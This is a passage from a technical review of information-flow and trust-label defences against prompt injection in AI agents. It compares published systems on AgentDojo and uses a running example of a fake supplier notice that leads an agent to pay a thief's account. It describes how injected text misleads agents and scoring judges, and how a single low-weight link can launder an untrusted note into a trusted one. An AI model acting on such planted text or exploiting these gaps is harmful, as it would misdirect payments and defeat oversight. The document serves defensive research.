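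The planner in SPA writes one complete plan per request, in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, branch, and loop. Code propagates labels through the whole plan and rejects the plan before any tool runs if a step would break a policy. The planner never retries, so an attacker can't use a series of rejections to steer it toward a plan that passes.

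After the plan runs, the runtime stores each result as a value, a label and a description that the planner can see. The description contains the data format, the purpose of the step, what the result represents and which request produced it. On Tuesday the planner can tell from the description that Monday's invoice is relevant, but it can't read the invoice. When the plan retrieves the value, the value still has its old label.

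SPA also covers untrusted influence on decisions. If a plan branches on untrusted information, every step in both branches counts as untrusted. In the warehouse example, the runtime would therefore treat the deposit as untrusted even though the account number came from the firm's own records.

*SPA* reports tests on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. Four of 949 attacks succeeded without label checks, all in banking, and none succeeded with them. In a version that spreads each task over two to five requests, the success rate was 0.3% without labels and 0.2% with them, and some of the remaining successes were runs where the label check had rejected the plan. Planning before reading evidently stopped nearly all of these attacks alone. *SPA* acknowledges that its attack barely tests poisoned notes that become harmful later. The case for using stored labels against such notes still depends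 more on the proof than on measured attacks.

### The over-tainting objection

The main objection to label propagation is that one untrusted input taints everything after it. Microsoft lists this as a limitation of its framework, where an untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report from the conversation. Notes make the problem worse because a runtime may add them to the context at the start of a session. A single note about Norbury's website could then stop the assistant from paying any supplier that day.

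Microsoft is considering letting labels weaken when the framework compacts a conversation. But a summary of the Norbury notice still comes from the website, so weakening its label treats it as endorsed when no person has endorsed it. Other approaches reduce the burden without relaxing the rule.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

The FIDES tests directly measure the first of these replies. They compare GPT-4o's performance on AgentDojo, with no attacks, under three arrangements. The last row is a simple average of the four areas.

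| Tasks completed | No label checks | Label checks, planner reads everything | Label checks, untrusted text hidden (FIDES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Labels alone halved the number of completed tasks, and hiding text recovered about 8 points. In Travel, hiding text lowered task completion instead. It brought little benefit there because many of the tools accept untrusted input anyway, and GPT-4o often confused the variable names or failed to consult the quarantined model when it should have.

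Some of this loss comes from the model rather than the labels. With the checks off, hiding text lowered the score by 23.7 points on GPT-4o but only 6.3 on o1, a later model trained to reason before answering. With the checks on, FIDES beat the agent that reads everything by 16 points on o1, and its score in travel rose from 41% to 68%.

A better model can't eliminate the remaining task failures. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads. Many of these tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside, and a system that refuses to follow instructions from untrusted files is supposed to fail them.

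### Planning that anticipates the labels

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable it didn't need and be unable to send an email two steps later. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid this. Its tool descriptions include the policies, and the planner is given the label of its own conversation. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. The planner is still a language model and can choose badly, but the runtime still computes the labels and enforces the policies, so a bad choice only wastes time or requires an extra approval.

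PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text before it reads the text, so that the user doesn't have to approve each action afterwards. If an email contains ten chores that each need a trusted context, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This also makes a mistake more harmful, since a user who endorses a poisoned email has allowed all ten actions.

Kolluri and colleagues also object to how earlier studies counted the cost of labels. Those studies compared a protected agent that worked alone with an unprotected one that nobody supervised. Real products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before consequential actions, so an unprotected agent takes up its user's time as well. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could finish without any approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

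| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels, planner reads everything | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels let an agent do more alone. On the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA and FIDES completed similar shares of the tasks when they could ask for help (73.2% and 75.7%), but PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals (19.2 in total, against 36.8).

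The comparison is fair for a firm that would otherwise approve every payment by hand, but it favors labels too much for a firm that would have let the agent run unsupervised. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that people approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones, although they cite evidence that frequent prompts make people careless. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest showing the labels there because an attacker can't change them. A label check replaces approvals only as a defense against attacks, since it doesn't catch cases where the model misunderstood the user.

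### Labels for each argument

Hiding text keeps the planner's decisions trusted, but the values inside the variables remain untrusted, and a strict gate may still block them. SPA hides all outside text from the planner, yet switching on the label checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% when the tasks ran over several requests. About half of the single-request runs ended at the label check. SPA requires every argument of a call to meet the same trust level, so a payment to a trusted account would fail if its memo line quoted Norbury's website.

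PACT, the gate from Fan and colleagues that checks each argument by its role, would let that payment through. It requires a trusted source for commands, credentials, and targets such as accounts. When the agent combines values, the result keeps all their sources and takes the lowest trust level among them. A trusted procedure can issue a certificate that clears one specific objection for one kind of argument only, which corresponds to a narrow endorsement.

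A FIDES policy can demand a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message, so Fan and colleagues understate the system when they present it as judging whole calls. PACT adds a standard set of roles and a way to assign them automatically. In an AgentDojo test with Qwen-turbo, a weaker model, the agent completed 14.4% of tasks when every argument required user-level trust, compared with 18.6% when each role had its own requirement. In separate controlled scenarios, the share of attacks PACT stopped fell from 100% to 80% when it no longer tracked sources from one step to the next.

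On the three models that Fan and colleagues consider strongest, PACT and CaMeL both stopped every AgentDojo attack, and PACT completed more tasks:

| Tasks completed | No defense | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

The security result is weaker than it sounds. The published percentages imply that, without any defense, only one of the 27 attacks succeeded on each of the two Qwen models and only three on GPT-4o-mini. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence because it rests on 97 tasks per model.

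PACT's rule needs no model judgment, but the automatic version in these tests used a language model to classify the sources of arguments that were still unclear after exact matching and fixed rules. On 20 real tools, the system identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time and the role 87.1% of the time. In uncertain cases, it assigned the less trusted label, which blocks honest work more often than it lets attacks through. A runtime that recorded every source as the data moved would not need to infer them.

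Argument labels also fail to stop some attacks. If email content may come from any source, a false statement from Norbury's website can go into a message to the firm's accountant, provided the recipient is legitimate. If the thief's notice is the only source for account 4471, PACT blocks the payment, just as a stricter gate would.

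## The case for model judgements within limits set by the runtime

Strict label propagation would block a payment to another supplier, Harlow Inks, if the note about Norbury were in the context, even though Harlow's account number comes from the firm's own records. A middle position keeps the runtime's record of what entered the context and adds an estimate of which inputs affected the action. If the Norbury note didn't affect the Harlow payment, the payment doesn't have to carry the note's label.

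That estimate has to come from something fallible, usually a language model or a statistical comparison of texts. An attacker who can't edit the runtime's database may still be able to mislead this judge. The harm depends on what the judge controls. In some designs, it chooses what the model may read, and the runtime labels the result according to what the model read. In others, it removes a label from a note that the model wrote with the untrusted text in its context.

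### Answering again without the untrusted text

An early design of this kind dates from October 2024. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from an answer that the model has written with every document in view. Their system then does the following:

1. Code sets aside the documents below some trust level and measures how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the rest.
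2. If the answer is still almost as likely, the model answers again from the reduced set.
3. The system returns only the new answer, with the label of the reduced set.

The measure of likelihood is perplexity. If the model gives the *n* tokens of an answer the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A low perplexity means the model gives the answer a high probability. The system accepts the reduced set if the perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance, λ, that the developer sets. In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page giving about 8.4 million and an untrusted page giving about 8 million. The answer "8.4 million" is still likely without the untrusted page, so the system can label it trusted.

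This test can overlook a small but important detail, because perplexity averages over the whole answer. Take a note of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, so that the perplexity is 2. Norbury's website is the only source of the new account number, and removing it lowers the probability of that one token to 0.001. The perplexity rises only to about 2.34. With a tolerance of 0.5, the system would wrongly treat the website as irrelevant.

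The mistake still doesn't give the account number a trusted label, because the system throws away the note it tested. The model writes a new one without the website, and that note can't draw 4471 from its sources unless a trusted document also contains it. Siddiqui and colleagues point out more generally that even if injected text misleads the estimate, the returned answer depends only on documents that its label covers. The untrusted website can still influence whether the system keeps or drops it, but with two trust levels that choice is a single bit, like the yes-or-no answers that FIDES can accept from its quarantined model.

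Their tests on news articles show why the second answer matters. They paired reliable and unreliable articles on similar topics and generated 3,465 questions, including 647 for which the strict label was harsher than necessary. When the right articles were always in the context, the method relaxed the label for 57% of those 647 with the smaller of two Llama-2 models and 39% with the larger. But among the answers whose labels it relaxed, it had dropped the label of a needed article in 23% of cases with the smaller model and 19% with the larger. Those errors would have been laundering if the system had kept the original answers and changed only their labels, but because the model answers again, the new answers lose information instead.

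The search takes few model calls when there are only two trust levels. With many labels that have no fixed order, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

### Asking the model what it used

A simpler method is to ask the model which documents influenced its answer. Siddiqui and colleagues used this as their baseline, which they called introspection. They spread invented social security numbers and birth dates over 128 documents, with some facts repeated, and gave the model 14 documents for each question. A correct response had to list every smallest combination of documents that contained the answer.

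| Method | Exactly right, Llama-2 7B | Exactly right, Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the effect of removing documents | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Ask the model | 1.6% | 12.7% |

When asked directly, the smaller model answered one of 63 questions correctly, and the larger one answered eight. The test was harsh because there are more than 16,000 possible combinations of 14 documents, and a response that missed one valid combination counted as wrong. The model saw only one worked example, and Siddiqui and colleagues say that better prompting might raise the scores. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the improvement with size suggests that current models would do better.

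The test also requires more than labelling does. To label the Norbury note, a model only has to recognize that the account number came from the website, not work out every other combination of texts that could have supplied it. But the result shows that a model can answer a question correctly without being able to work out which documents the answer required.

Such reports are even less reliable during an attack. If an attacker can get a model to mislabel its own output, as in the FATH retests, the model's report can't be the only evidence of whether the website influenced it.

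### Hiding text before the model acts

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that makes the estimate before every action. The runtime divides the conversation into labelled regions. A screener picks the regions that the next step needs, and the runtime combines their labels into one label for the step. It then hides every region that is less trusted or more secret than this label allows. If the model proposes an action that the label forbids, the runtime asks the user.

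For the Harlow payment, the screener should pick the employee's request and Harlow's records. The runtime then hides the Norbury note, and the payment goes ahead because both picked sources are trusted. If the screener picks the Norbury note by mistake, the step becomes untrusted and an employee has to answer an unnecessary prompt. The screener could also wrongly leave the note out when an employee asks for Norbury's invoice to be paid. The runtime would then hide the note, and the assistant wouldn't know that Norbury had announced a new account. It might send the money to the old account, which would be wrong if Norbury had really moved banks, but it couldn't pay the thief because of a note it can't see.

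Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that a screener's mistakes can reduce usefulness but not security. One of their two screeners is a language model, GPT-4o. The runtime wraps each region of text in numbered markers and prompts GPT-4o to pick the regions the next step needs. GPT-4o reads the untrusted text while choosing, so injected text could include instructions aimed at it. But the runtime never hides trusted text from the agent, so with two trust levels a hijacked screener could only make the runtime hide the untrusted text or treat the step as untrusted.

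The other screener uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The agent first drafts its next message with no text hidden. A small open model then processes the conversation and the draft, and code calculates how much harder the draft would be to predict without each input token. A neural network turns these scores into a yes or no for each region, the runtime hides text accordingly, and the agent writes its real message. The network was right 81% of the time on test data. In a preliminary study, the scores often separated relevant from irrelevant text, but less clearly for some agents. Of the inputs that a tool call did depend on, 14% scored below 0.2 with GPT-4o as the agent and 44% with Claude.

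On AgentDojo, with 629 combinations of task and attack, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke its policy. Under attack, RTBAS with the language-model screener completed less than 1% fewer tasks than an undefended agent, and RTBAS with the attention screener completed 3% fewer. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4% respectively. The runtime skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a user, so asking real users could recover some of the lost tasks. Results were much worse on Slack tasks, where completion fell to 22% with the language model and 33% with attention. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a website and act on it, so the action depends on untrusted text and no screener can dismiss that text as irrelevant.

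Zhong and colleagues also checked how accurately the screeners chose. They wrote 37 tasks involving private data and recorded which categories of data each tool call used. The language model matched this record exactly 70% of the time. The attention screener did so 57% of the time, the same as assuming that every call used all the private data in view. On the easier question of when to ask the user, the language model asked unnecessarily in 8% of tasks and the attention screener in 16%, compared with 30% for a system that always asked.

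Either screener roughly doubled the time and cost of a banking task, and neither can correct a wrong starting label. In one AgentDojo case, the runtime trusted text because the user had written it, so the system didn't track the possible injection it contained.

### Signed notes with weighted links

In both of these designs, the model works without the text that the judge has dismissed, whether it is redoing the work or doing it for the first time. MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) can instead change a note's label without changing its text.

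Each memory entry has a writer, a trust level, a list of parent entries and a weight for each parent. The writer's cryptographic signature covers all these fields, so nobody without a registered signing key can change the label unnoticed. An append-only log records every entry and deletion. The trust level therefore persists between sessions, which matters for a note written on March 2 and used on March 9.

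Signatures alone turned out to be a weak defense. Ouyang and Hou compared three set-ups on three scripted attacks:

| Attack | No defense | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a registered key plants a note | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Poisoned text enters as an entry signed by the agent | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| The agent summarizes an untrusted text and signs the summary | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

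A signature proves who wrote an entry, but not what the writer had read. The assistant wrote the Norbury note, so the note's signature is valid even though the account number came from a thief. To catch this, the runtime has to follow the links from the note to its parents.

The weights, between 0 and 1, estimate how much each parent influenced the new entry. In the simplest setting, every text that the runtime retrieved for the model gets a weight of 1. Alternatively, a second language model can score each parent, or software can read the weights from the attention of an open model. MemLineage numbers its trust levels from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. A derived entry gets the highest number among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold, τ:

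level(entry) = max of level(parent), over parents with weight > τ

If no parent exceeds the threshold, the entry becomes trusted. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any chain of rewrites in which every link exceeds the threshold. The proof is an induction like the one for strict propagation, but it depends on the judge scoring every link correctly.

### How one weak link launders a note

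In one of their examples, the judge's scores fall with each rewrite. The first link weighs 0.9, and each later link weighs 0.7 times as much as the one before, so link *k* weighs 0.9 × 0.7^(*k* − 1). Suppose the assistant tidies the Norbury note repeatedly and the threshold is 0.30.

| Link | Weight | Above 0.30? | Label on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | yes | external |
| 2 | 0.63 | yes | external |
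| 3 | 0.44 | yes | external |
| 4 | 0.31 | yes | external |
| 5 | 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22 | no | trusted |

The fifth version may still contain account 4471. Nobody has confirmed the account, but the gate now treats the note as trusted, and it will treat any sixth version made from it the same way, whatever weight the judge gives that link. One missed link is enough to cause this, even after four correct scores. A higher threshold makes the problem worse because the label disappears sooner. At 0.50 it disappears at the third link, while at 0.10 it lasts through the seventh.

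The falling weights are an assumption. Ouyang and Hou call the pattern realistic, but they programmed it into a script that stood in for the judge. A real model might give a nearly identical rewrite a weight close to 1 every time, or it might miss a link at the first step.

An attacker might also try to lower a weight, for example with text on Norbury's website that instructs the scoring model to rate the page as irrelevant. MemLineage reduces this risk by passing the texts to the judge as data strings, instructing it not to obey anything in them, and limiting their length. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that these measures don't remove the risk. The software also assigns a low weight if the connection to the judge fails, which they describe as the safe choice. But their own rule drops a parent whose weight is below the threshold, so a network failure could turn an untrusted note into a trusted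 one.

They suggest making an entry untrusted by default when no parent passes the threshold. That would stop the laundering in the table, but it wouldn't help if the note also had a trusted parent with a high weight, such as the employee's question about Friday deliveries. In one of their scripted cases, an external parent with a weight of 0.20 fell below the threshold of 0.30 while trusted parents stayed above it, and the forbidden action went ahead.

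Their stricter setting counts an untrusted parent whenever its weight is above zero. This closes the gap for parents that the runtime has recorded, but it gives the judge's scores little effect, because the judge can clear a text only by scoring it at exactly zero. Another strict rule blocks sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parents. It also blocks a harmless reminder that a user saved directly, unless the user confirms it again.

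### What the MemLineage tests measured

The perfect scores against the three attacks come from the setting in which every parent has a weight of 1. That setting involves no judgment about influence, so MemLineage follows nearly the same rule as strict propagation. The results support carrying system labels from one session to the next, but they don't show that a model can safely decide which labels to drop. Ouyang and Hou tested the scoring model only through the script and left the attention method for later work.

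The scripted harness also fixes the attacker's texts and the agent's behavior, so each attack always succeeds or always fails. Runs with real models were small. In one workflow, an agent summarized an untrusted vendor document and used the summary in a later session. Without a defense, GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 25% of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 20% of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, but with so few trials, GPT-5.3-Codex's true rate under that defense could be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never took the action, even without a defense.

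MemLineage also tries to recover from a blocked payment. If the attacker supplied the recipient and a trusted bill contains a different one, the gate replaces the recipient and retries. In a test on six banking tasks, with an agent set up to trust instructions in tool results, two tasks were completed when the gate only refused the attacker's call, and four when it made this repair. Both methods stopped all six attacks. The trusted values in that test came from the benchmark's correct answers, which a working firm wouldn't have. The firm might have an old Norbury invoice with the old account number. Paying that account would keep the money from the thief but send it to the wrong place if Norbury had really changed banks.

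### Matching sentences to sources from outside

MemLineage needs a way to judge influence, and *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests one on text from real models. The service runs beside the agent without querying the model. For each sentence the agent writes, it finds the passage in each input document whose words match best. It then numerically compares the meaning of each passage with that of the sentence and chooses the closest document. It uses the similarity as a confidence score and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, it attributed a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

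The comparison doesn't involve following instructions, so text telling it to ignore a source would have no direct effect. But on 198 sentences from three models, it identified the type of source (user, web or model) correctly only 66% to 79% of the time. Over sessions of 3 to 40 turns, it was correct 55% to 63% of the time. The sentences were in Chinese, and a language model helped to produce the reference labels.

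The kind of mistake matters more for security than the overall error rate. In another test, the service was supposed to detect when an agent stopped using a web page. It failed in seven of ten sessions because it had attributed the page's content to the user's question, which was about the same subject. The employee's question about Norbury and the notice on Norbury's website also share a subject, so if the runtime took its trust labels from this service, it could attribute the thief's notice to the employee.

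Hou and colleagues don't propose that use, and they treat security as outside the scope of their work. They want to help people trace incidents and to shorten an agent's context by removing documents it no longer needs. An investigator looking for notes from the tampered website could use such scores to decide which notes to read first. If the runtime's full list of inputs was still available, a wrong score would only waste some reading time.

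### Lowering trust without raising it

A runtime can also accept a model's judgment only when it lowers trust, as the memory system in *Utility Under Attack* does. With trusted as 1 and untrusted as 0, the rule is

final label = min(runtime's label, model's label)

The induction proof for strict propagation still holds under this rule. A descendant of Norbury's website has the runtime label 0, and no answer from the model can raise the minimum above 0. Even an attacker with full control of the model's judgment can't make the thief's account trusted. The attacker could persuade the model to mark Harlow's genuine records as untrusted, which would delay Harlow's payments until an employee endorsed the records again. The delay could be costly, but the money would stay in the firm's account.

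Letting the model lower a note's trust label is useful when the runtime has set it too high. If an employee copies the notice from Norbury's website into the chat, the runtime labels the message as trusted. A model that reads it may flag the unexplained change of bank details and mark the resulting note as unconfirmed. A model might also have caught the suspicious text that RTBAS treated as trusted because the user had written it. If the model misses such a warning sign, the firm is no worse off than with the runtime's label alone.

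However, this rule can't reduce over-tainting. Releasing the Harlow payment while the Norbury note is in the context requires a more trusted label than strict propagation would give. RTBAS and the method from Siddiqui and colleagues achieve this without letting the judge mark untrusted text as trusted. The runtime removes the text and then applies the ordinary rule to what is left. MemLineage's weighted links let the judge approve text that stays in the note, so a low score can have the same effect as an endorsement, even though no person has given one.

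## How well sources survive paraphrase and summarization

Between March 2 and March 9, the assistant may rewrite its note about Norbury Paper several times with no attacker involved. When space is short, the model can easily cut the phrase "nobody at the firm has confirmed it." A system label avoids this problem, but the software that merges notes has to copy it correctly. Researchers have measured the loss of source information from text much more often than from the software's records.

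### How often rewriting loses the source

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studies rewrites that keep a claim but lose who said it, how sure they were or when it held. In one example, an agent hears that "someone said" Alice got a promotion that morning, and stores a note that Alice became an administrator on August 3. The promotion may be real, but the note doesn't show that the agent's information was hearsay.

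Kwon compared two sets of model-written notes. For the first, a model turned email threads from the energy company Enron into 1,415 notes. Kwon labeled 101 of them without seeing which ones the FACTWASH software had flagged. The second set came from conversations that Kwon constructed to contain hearsay. The table shows what was wrong with the bad notes.

| Source of the notes | Bad notes | Bad because the claim lost its standing | Share |
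|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational hearsay | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Business email | 29 | 2 | 7% |

These are shares of the bad notes, not of all notes. In the email set, the other 27 bad notes contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, an email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics team could build a report, and the model stored that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. The email contained no hedge, so preserving hedges wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

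How often sources get lost therefore depends on what the agent reads. An employee's remark that Norbury "moved banks, I think" resembles the hearsay set, while a supplier's order confirmation resembles the email set. The 55% is an upper bound for conversation, since Kwon designed those conversations to bring out the problem. Kwon also labeled the notes alone and, on a second pass through 40 of them, gave 28 the same label as before. Both rates are less certain than the difference between them.

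Kwon also tested mem0, a product that extracts facts from conversations and stores them for an agent. In a single run, mem0 stored eight notes from ten hedged or second-hand statements, and FACTWASH flagged five of them. One statement was a rumor that Alice had admin access after a reorganization, but the stored note presented her promotion as a fact and added an approximate date. A flag doesn't prove that a note is bad, because FACTWASH also wrongly flagged one of five notes based on confident statements, and about a quarter of its flags on real notes are false alarms.

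In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested an explicit trust tag. The original notes reported another agent's claim that an action was authorized, and carried the tag "(UNVERIFIED)". Five open models wrote 250 shortened notes for storage. Two stronger models judged whether each shortened note still conveyed that nobody had verified the claim.

| Model that shortened the notes | Lost the tag itself | Lost its meaning |
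|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 90% |

Models lost the meaning much less often when summarizing a handoff (10% to 13% of outputs) than when shortening it into a memory. All five models in the table are small and date from 2024, and the test covered a single rewrite, so these rates don't carry over to current frontier models.

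Some of the rewritten notes kept the warning but separated it from the claim. One described the action as authorized and within policy, then ended with "Verification not available." A supplier note could similarly read "Norbury delivers on Fridays, account ends 4471, contact is J. Reed. Not confirmed." A reader can't tell which of the three facts is unconfirmed, but a program searching for "not confirmed" would count the label as intact.

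Summaries lose sources partly because developers, according to *Always-On Agents*, tune consolidation for retrieval quality and storage cost, so a summary can score well after dropping every source. Some instructions also discourage hedging. The summarizing prompt in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) tells the model to include only information that is certain and clearly stated. A model that applied this to the Norbury note could safely leave out the account number, but it could also keep the number and leave out the doubt about it.

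Asking for a more faithful summary doesn't necessarily preserve sources. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) distinguishes between whether a summary keeps a value and whether it says who wrote it. A prompt for fidelity in effect tells the model to keep every value in the conversation, including ones from untrusted text. The summary is then more likely to keep 4471, but it may still drop the words "from Norbury's website".

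### Why word lists catch only half of attributions

A runtime could compare each new note with its source and reject notes that have lost their attribution. FACTWASH does this without a language model. For each stored sentence, it finds the source sentence that shares the most content words, then checks whether the source contains a phrase such as "according to" or "reportedly" that has no counterpart in the note. If it can't find a matching source sentence, it reports the note as uncheckable instead of passing it.

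Kwon tested the word lists on sentences that other researchers had already annotated. On political news, the attribution list was right in 91% of the cases it picked out, but it found only 49% of the attributions. The negation list found 94% of the explicit negations in its test sentences.

The software handles negation better than attribution because English has a small, stable set of words for saying "not", whereas people can attribute a claim in any number of ways. Adding three terms to the negation list raised its success rate from 88% to 94%, and no further terms met Kwon's rule for inclusion. The same procedure raised the success rate for attribution only from 42% to 49%. The software still misses words such as "overheard" and "scuttlebutt".

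In another test, Kwon added forty terms to the software to catch a set of unusual hedges and attributions. Its catch rate on that set rose from 25% to 92%. On a new set of fourteen similar phrases, it caught only 14%. Three more rounds of additions raised this to 29%, a gain of two phrases.

A language model can recognize phrases that aren't on a list. On 200 sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 60% of the attributions, compared with 45% for the word list. But models did poorly when Kwon showed them a source and a note and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. Among 20 bad notes that a model had written from real text, Haiku 4.5 caught 30% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%, while the word lists caught 95%. The models' explanation for their misses was that the note preserved the core fact. They had checked the claim but not its source. Kwon tried only one wording of the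 question, and another might get better answers.

These results also make automatic measurements of source survival less certain. A program that counts surviving phrases will miss a source that the model has reworded, and a model acting as judge may pass a note because its main claim is correct.

### A shared convention for writers and readers

Losing a label does more damage when the remaining text looks normal. "Norbury's account ends in 4471" might be a confirmed fact that never had a warning or an unconfirmed claim that lost its warning. *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (Miao, Zhu and Jiang, 2026) studies the same ambiguity using grammar.

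In English, "I was exhausted" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender. Spanish normally requires a choice between *agotado* for a man and *agotada* for a woman. If an assistant translates a customer's message into a Spanish note and the runtime deletes the original, a later reader can't tell whether the customer stated their gender or the assistant guessed it.

The test used 300 pairs of English messages. One message in each pair stated a person's gender, whether a sibling was older or younger, or whether a relative was on the mother's or father's side, and the other left it open. A model translated each message into Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese or Mandarin and then answered a question about the missing or stated attribute. The results below combine five open models with 4 to 31 billion parameters.

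| What the model could read when answering | Stated attributes it recovered |
|---|---|
| The original message | 90.0% |
| The translated note alone | 34.2% |
| The note, after three unrelated exchanges | 29.6% |
| A rolling summary that compressed the message and note into two sentences | 13.1% |

In the second row, the models were right 90% of the time when they named an attribute, but their usual answer was that the message hadn't stated it. This was reasonable, because the translators had picked a single grammatical form in 52.5% of the notes where the message left the attribute open. A reader who trusts every form will repeat those guesses, but ignoring the forms altogether would lose real information.

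Miao and colleagues fix this with a convention that the writer and reader both follow. The writer must include both forms, as in *agotado/a*, when the message doesn't state an attribute, and uses a single form when it does. The reader is instructed to treat a double form as "not stated" and a single form as a verified fact.

A further check catches writers who ignore the rule. Before the runtime deletes the message, code swaps the form in the note and measures how much the message supports each version:

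support = (1/*k*) × [ln(*P*(note | message) / *P*(note | blank)) − ln(*P*(swapped note | message) / *P*(swapped note | blank))]

*k* is the number of words swapped, *P* is the probability the model assigns to the note, and "blank" is the message with its body removed but the sender's name left in. Comparing with the blank version cancels out any bias the model has toward one form or name. If the support is below 1, code replaces the single form with the double form.

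Suppose one word is in question, and restoring the message makes *agotada* three times as likely and *agotado* half as likely. The support is ln 3 − ln 0.5 ≈ 1.79, so *agotada* stays. If the message contains only "I was exhausted", restoring it should affect both versions about equally, so the support is close to 0 and the note changes to *agotado/a*.

The next table gives each model's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were correct with the share of stated attributes it recovered. The last two columns include the automatic check.

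| Model | No convention | Reader's rule only | Writer's rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 31.8 | 51.2 | 45.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 54.0 | 55.7 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.8 | 53.8 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 67.4 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.2 | 76.6 | 53.7 | 91.5 |

The largest Gemma model shows most clearly why one rule isn't enough. With only the reader's rule, it relied on forms the translator had guessed, and its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 73.4%. With only the writer's rule, the notes contained the distinction, but the reader still treated many single forms as ordinary grammar. With both, its accuracy was 99.6% and it recovered 84.7% of the stated attributes. On rolling summaries, its F1 score rose from 0.7 to 86.5.

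In a shorter instruction, Miao and colleagues told writers to use double forms for unstated attributes but gave no rule for stated ones. The writers used double forms for both, and on four of the five models the scores were worse than with no instruction. A prompt that only tells an assistant to mark unconfirmed facts might similarly lead it to mark confirmed facts as unconfirmed.

The convention also makes a careless writer more dangerous, because the reader now trusts the marks. Even after the automatic check, the smallest model used a single form in 20.7% of its notes about unstated attributes. It then asserted an unstated attribute in 27% of cases, up from 2.3% before the repair. Miao and colleagues recommend using the reader's rule only with writers that rarely make this mistake.

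The study tests personal attributes, not trust tags, so it can't show how often an agent would lose "unconfirmed". Its design could still apply to the Norbury note. The firm could require every note to say either "confirmed" or "unconfirmed", and tell the reader to treat a note with neither as unconfirmed. If a rewrite dropped the label, the result would be an extra phone call instead of a payment to the thief.

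### Fields, sentences and parentheses

The form of a label also affects whether it survives. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two versions, one with labeled fields and one with a parenthesis. Applied to Norbury, the first version would be:

> Norbury Paper's account ends in 4471.
> SOURCE: Norbury's website
> CERTAINTY: unconfirmed

The second would be:

> Norbury Paper's account ends in 4471 (per Norbury's website; unconfirmed).

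Each claim went into a batch of eight notes, along with unrelated facts such as the time of a weekly meeting. A model had to compress the batch to at most 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. The reader, a separate call to the same model, was given only the compressed text and the claim to look up. It classified the claim as stated as fact, stated with its doubt or source, or left out. Each form had 360 trials on each model, from 60 claims, two word limits and three repetitions.

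| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Label survived in fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Label survived in a parenthesis | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims where fields did better | 37 | 30 |
| Claims where the parenthesis did better | 2 | 8 |
| Ties | 21 | 22 |

Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction and a decision rule before running the test again on Haiku. The label survived in 28.6% of trials when it was in a field and in 13.1% when it was in parentheses, almost the same gap as before.

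Even the better form lost the label in about 70% of trials on Haiku and 44% on Sonnet. But many of those trials lost the whole claim, which matters less for a payment. The Haiku trials divide as follows:

| Outcome on Haiku 4.5, out of 360 | Fields | Parenthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim kept with its label | 109 | 52 |
| Claim kept as a bare fact | 52 | 80 |
| Claim dropped | 199 | 228 |

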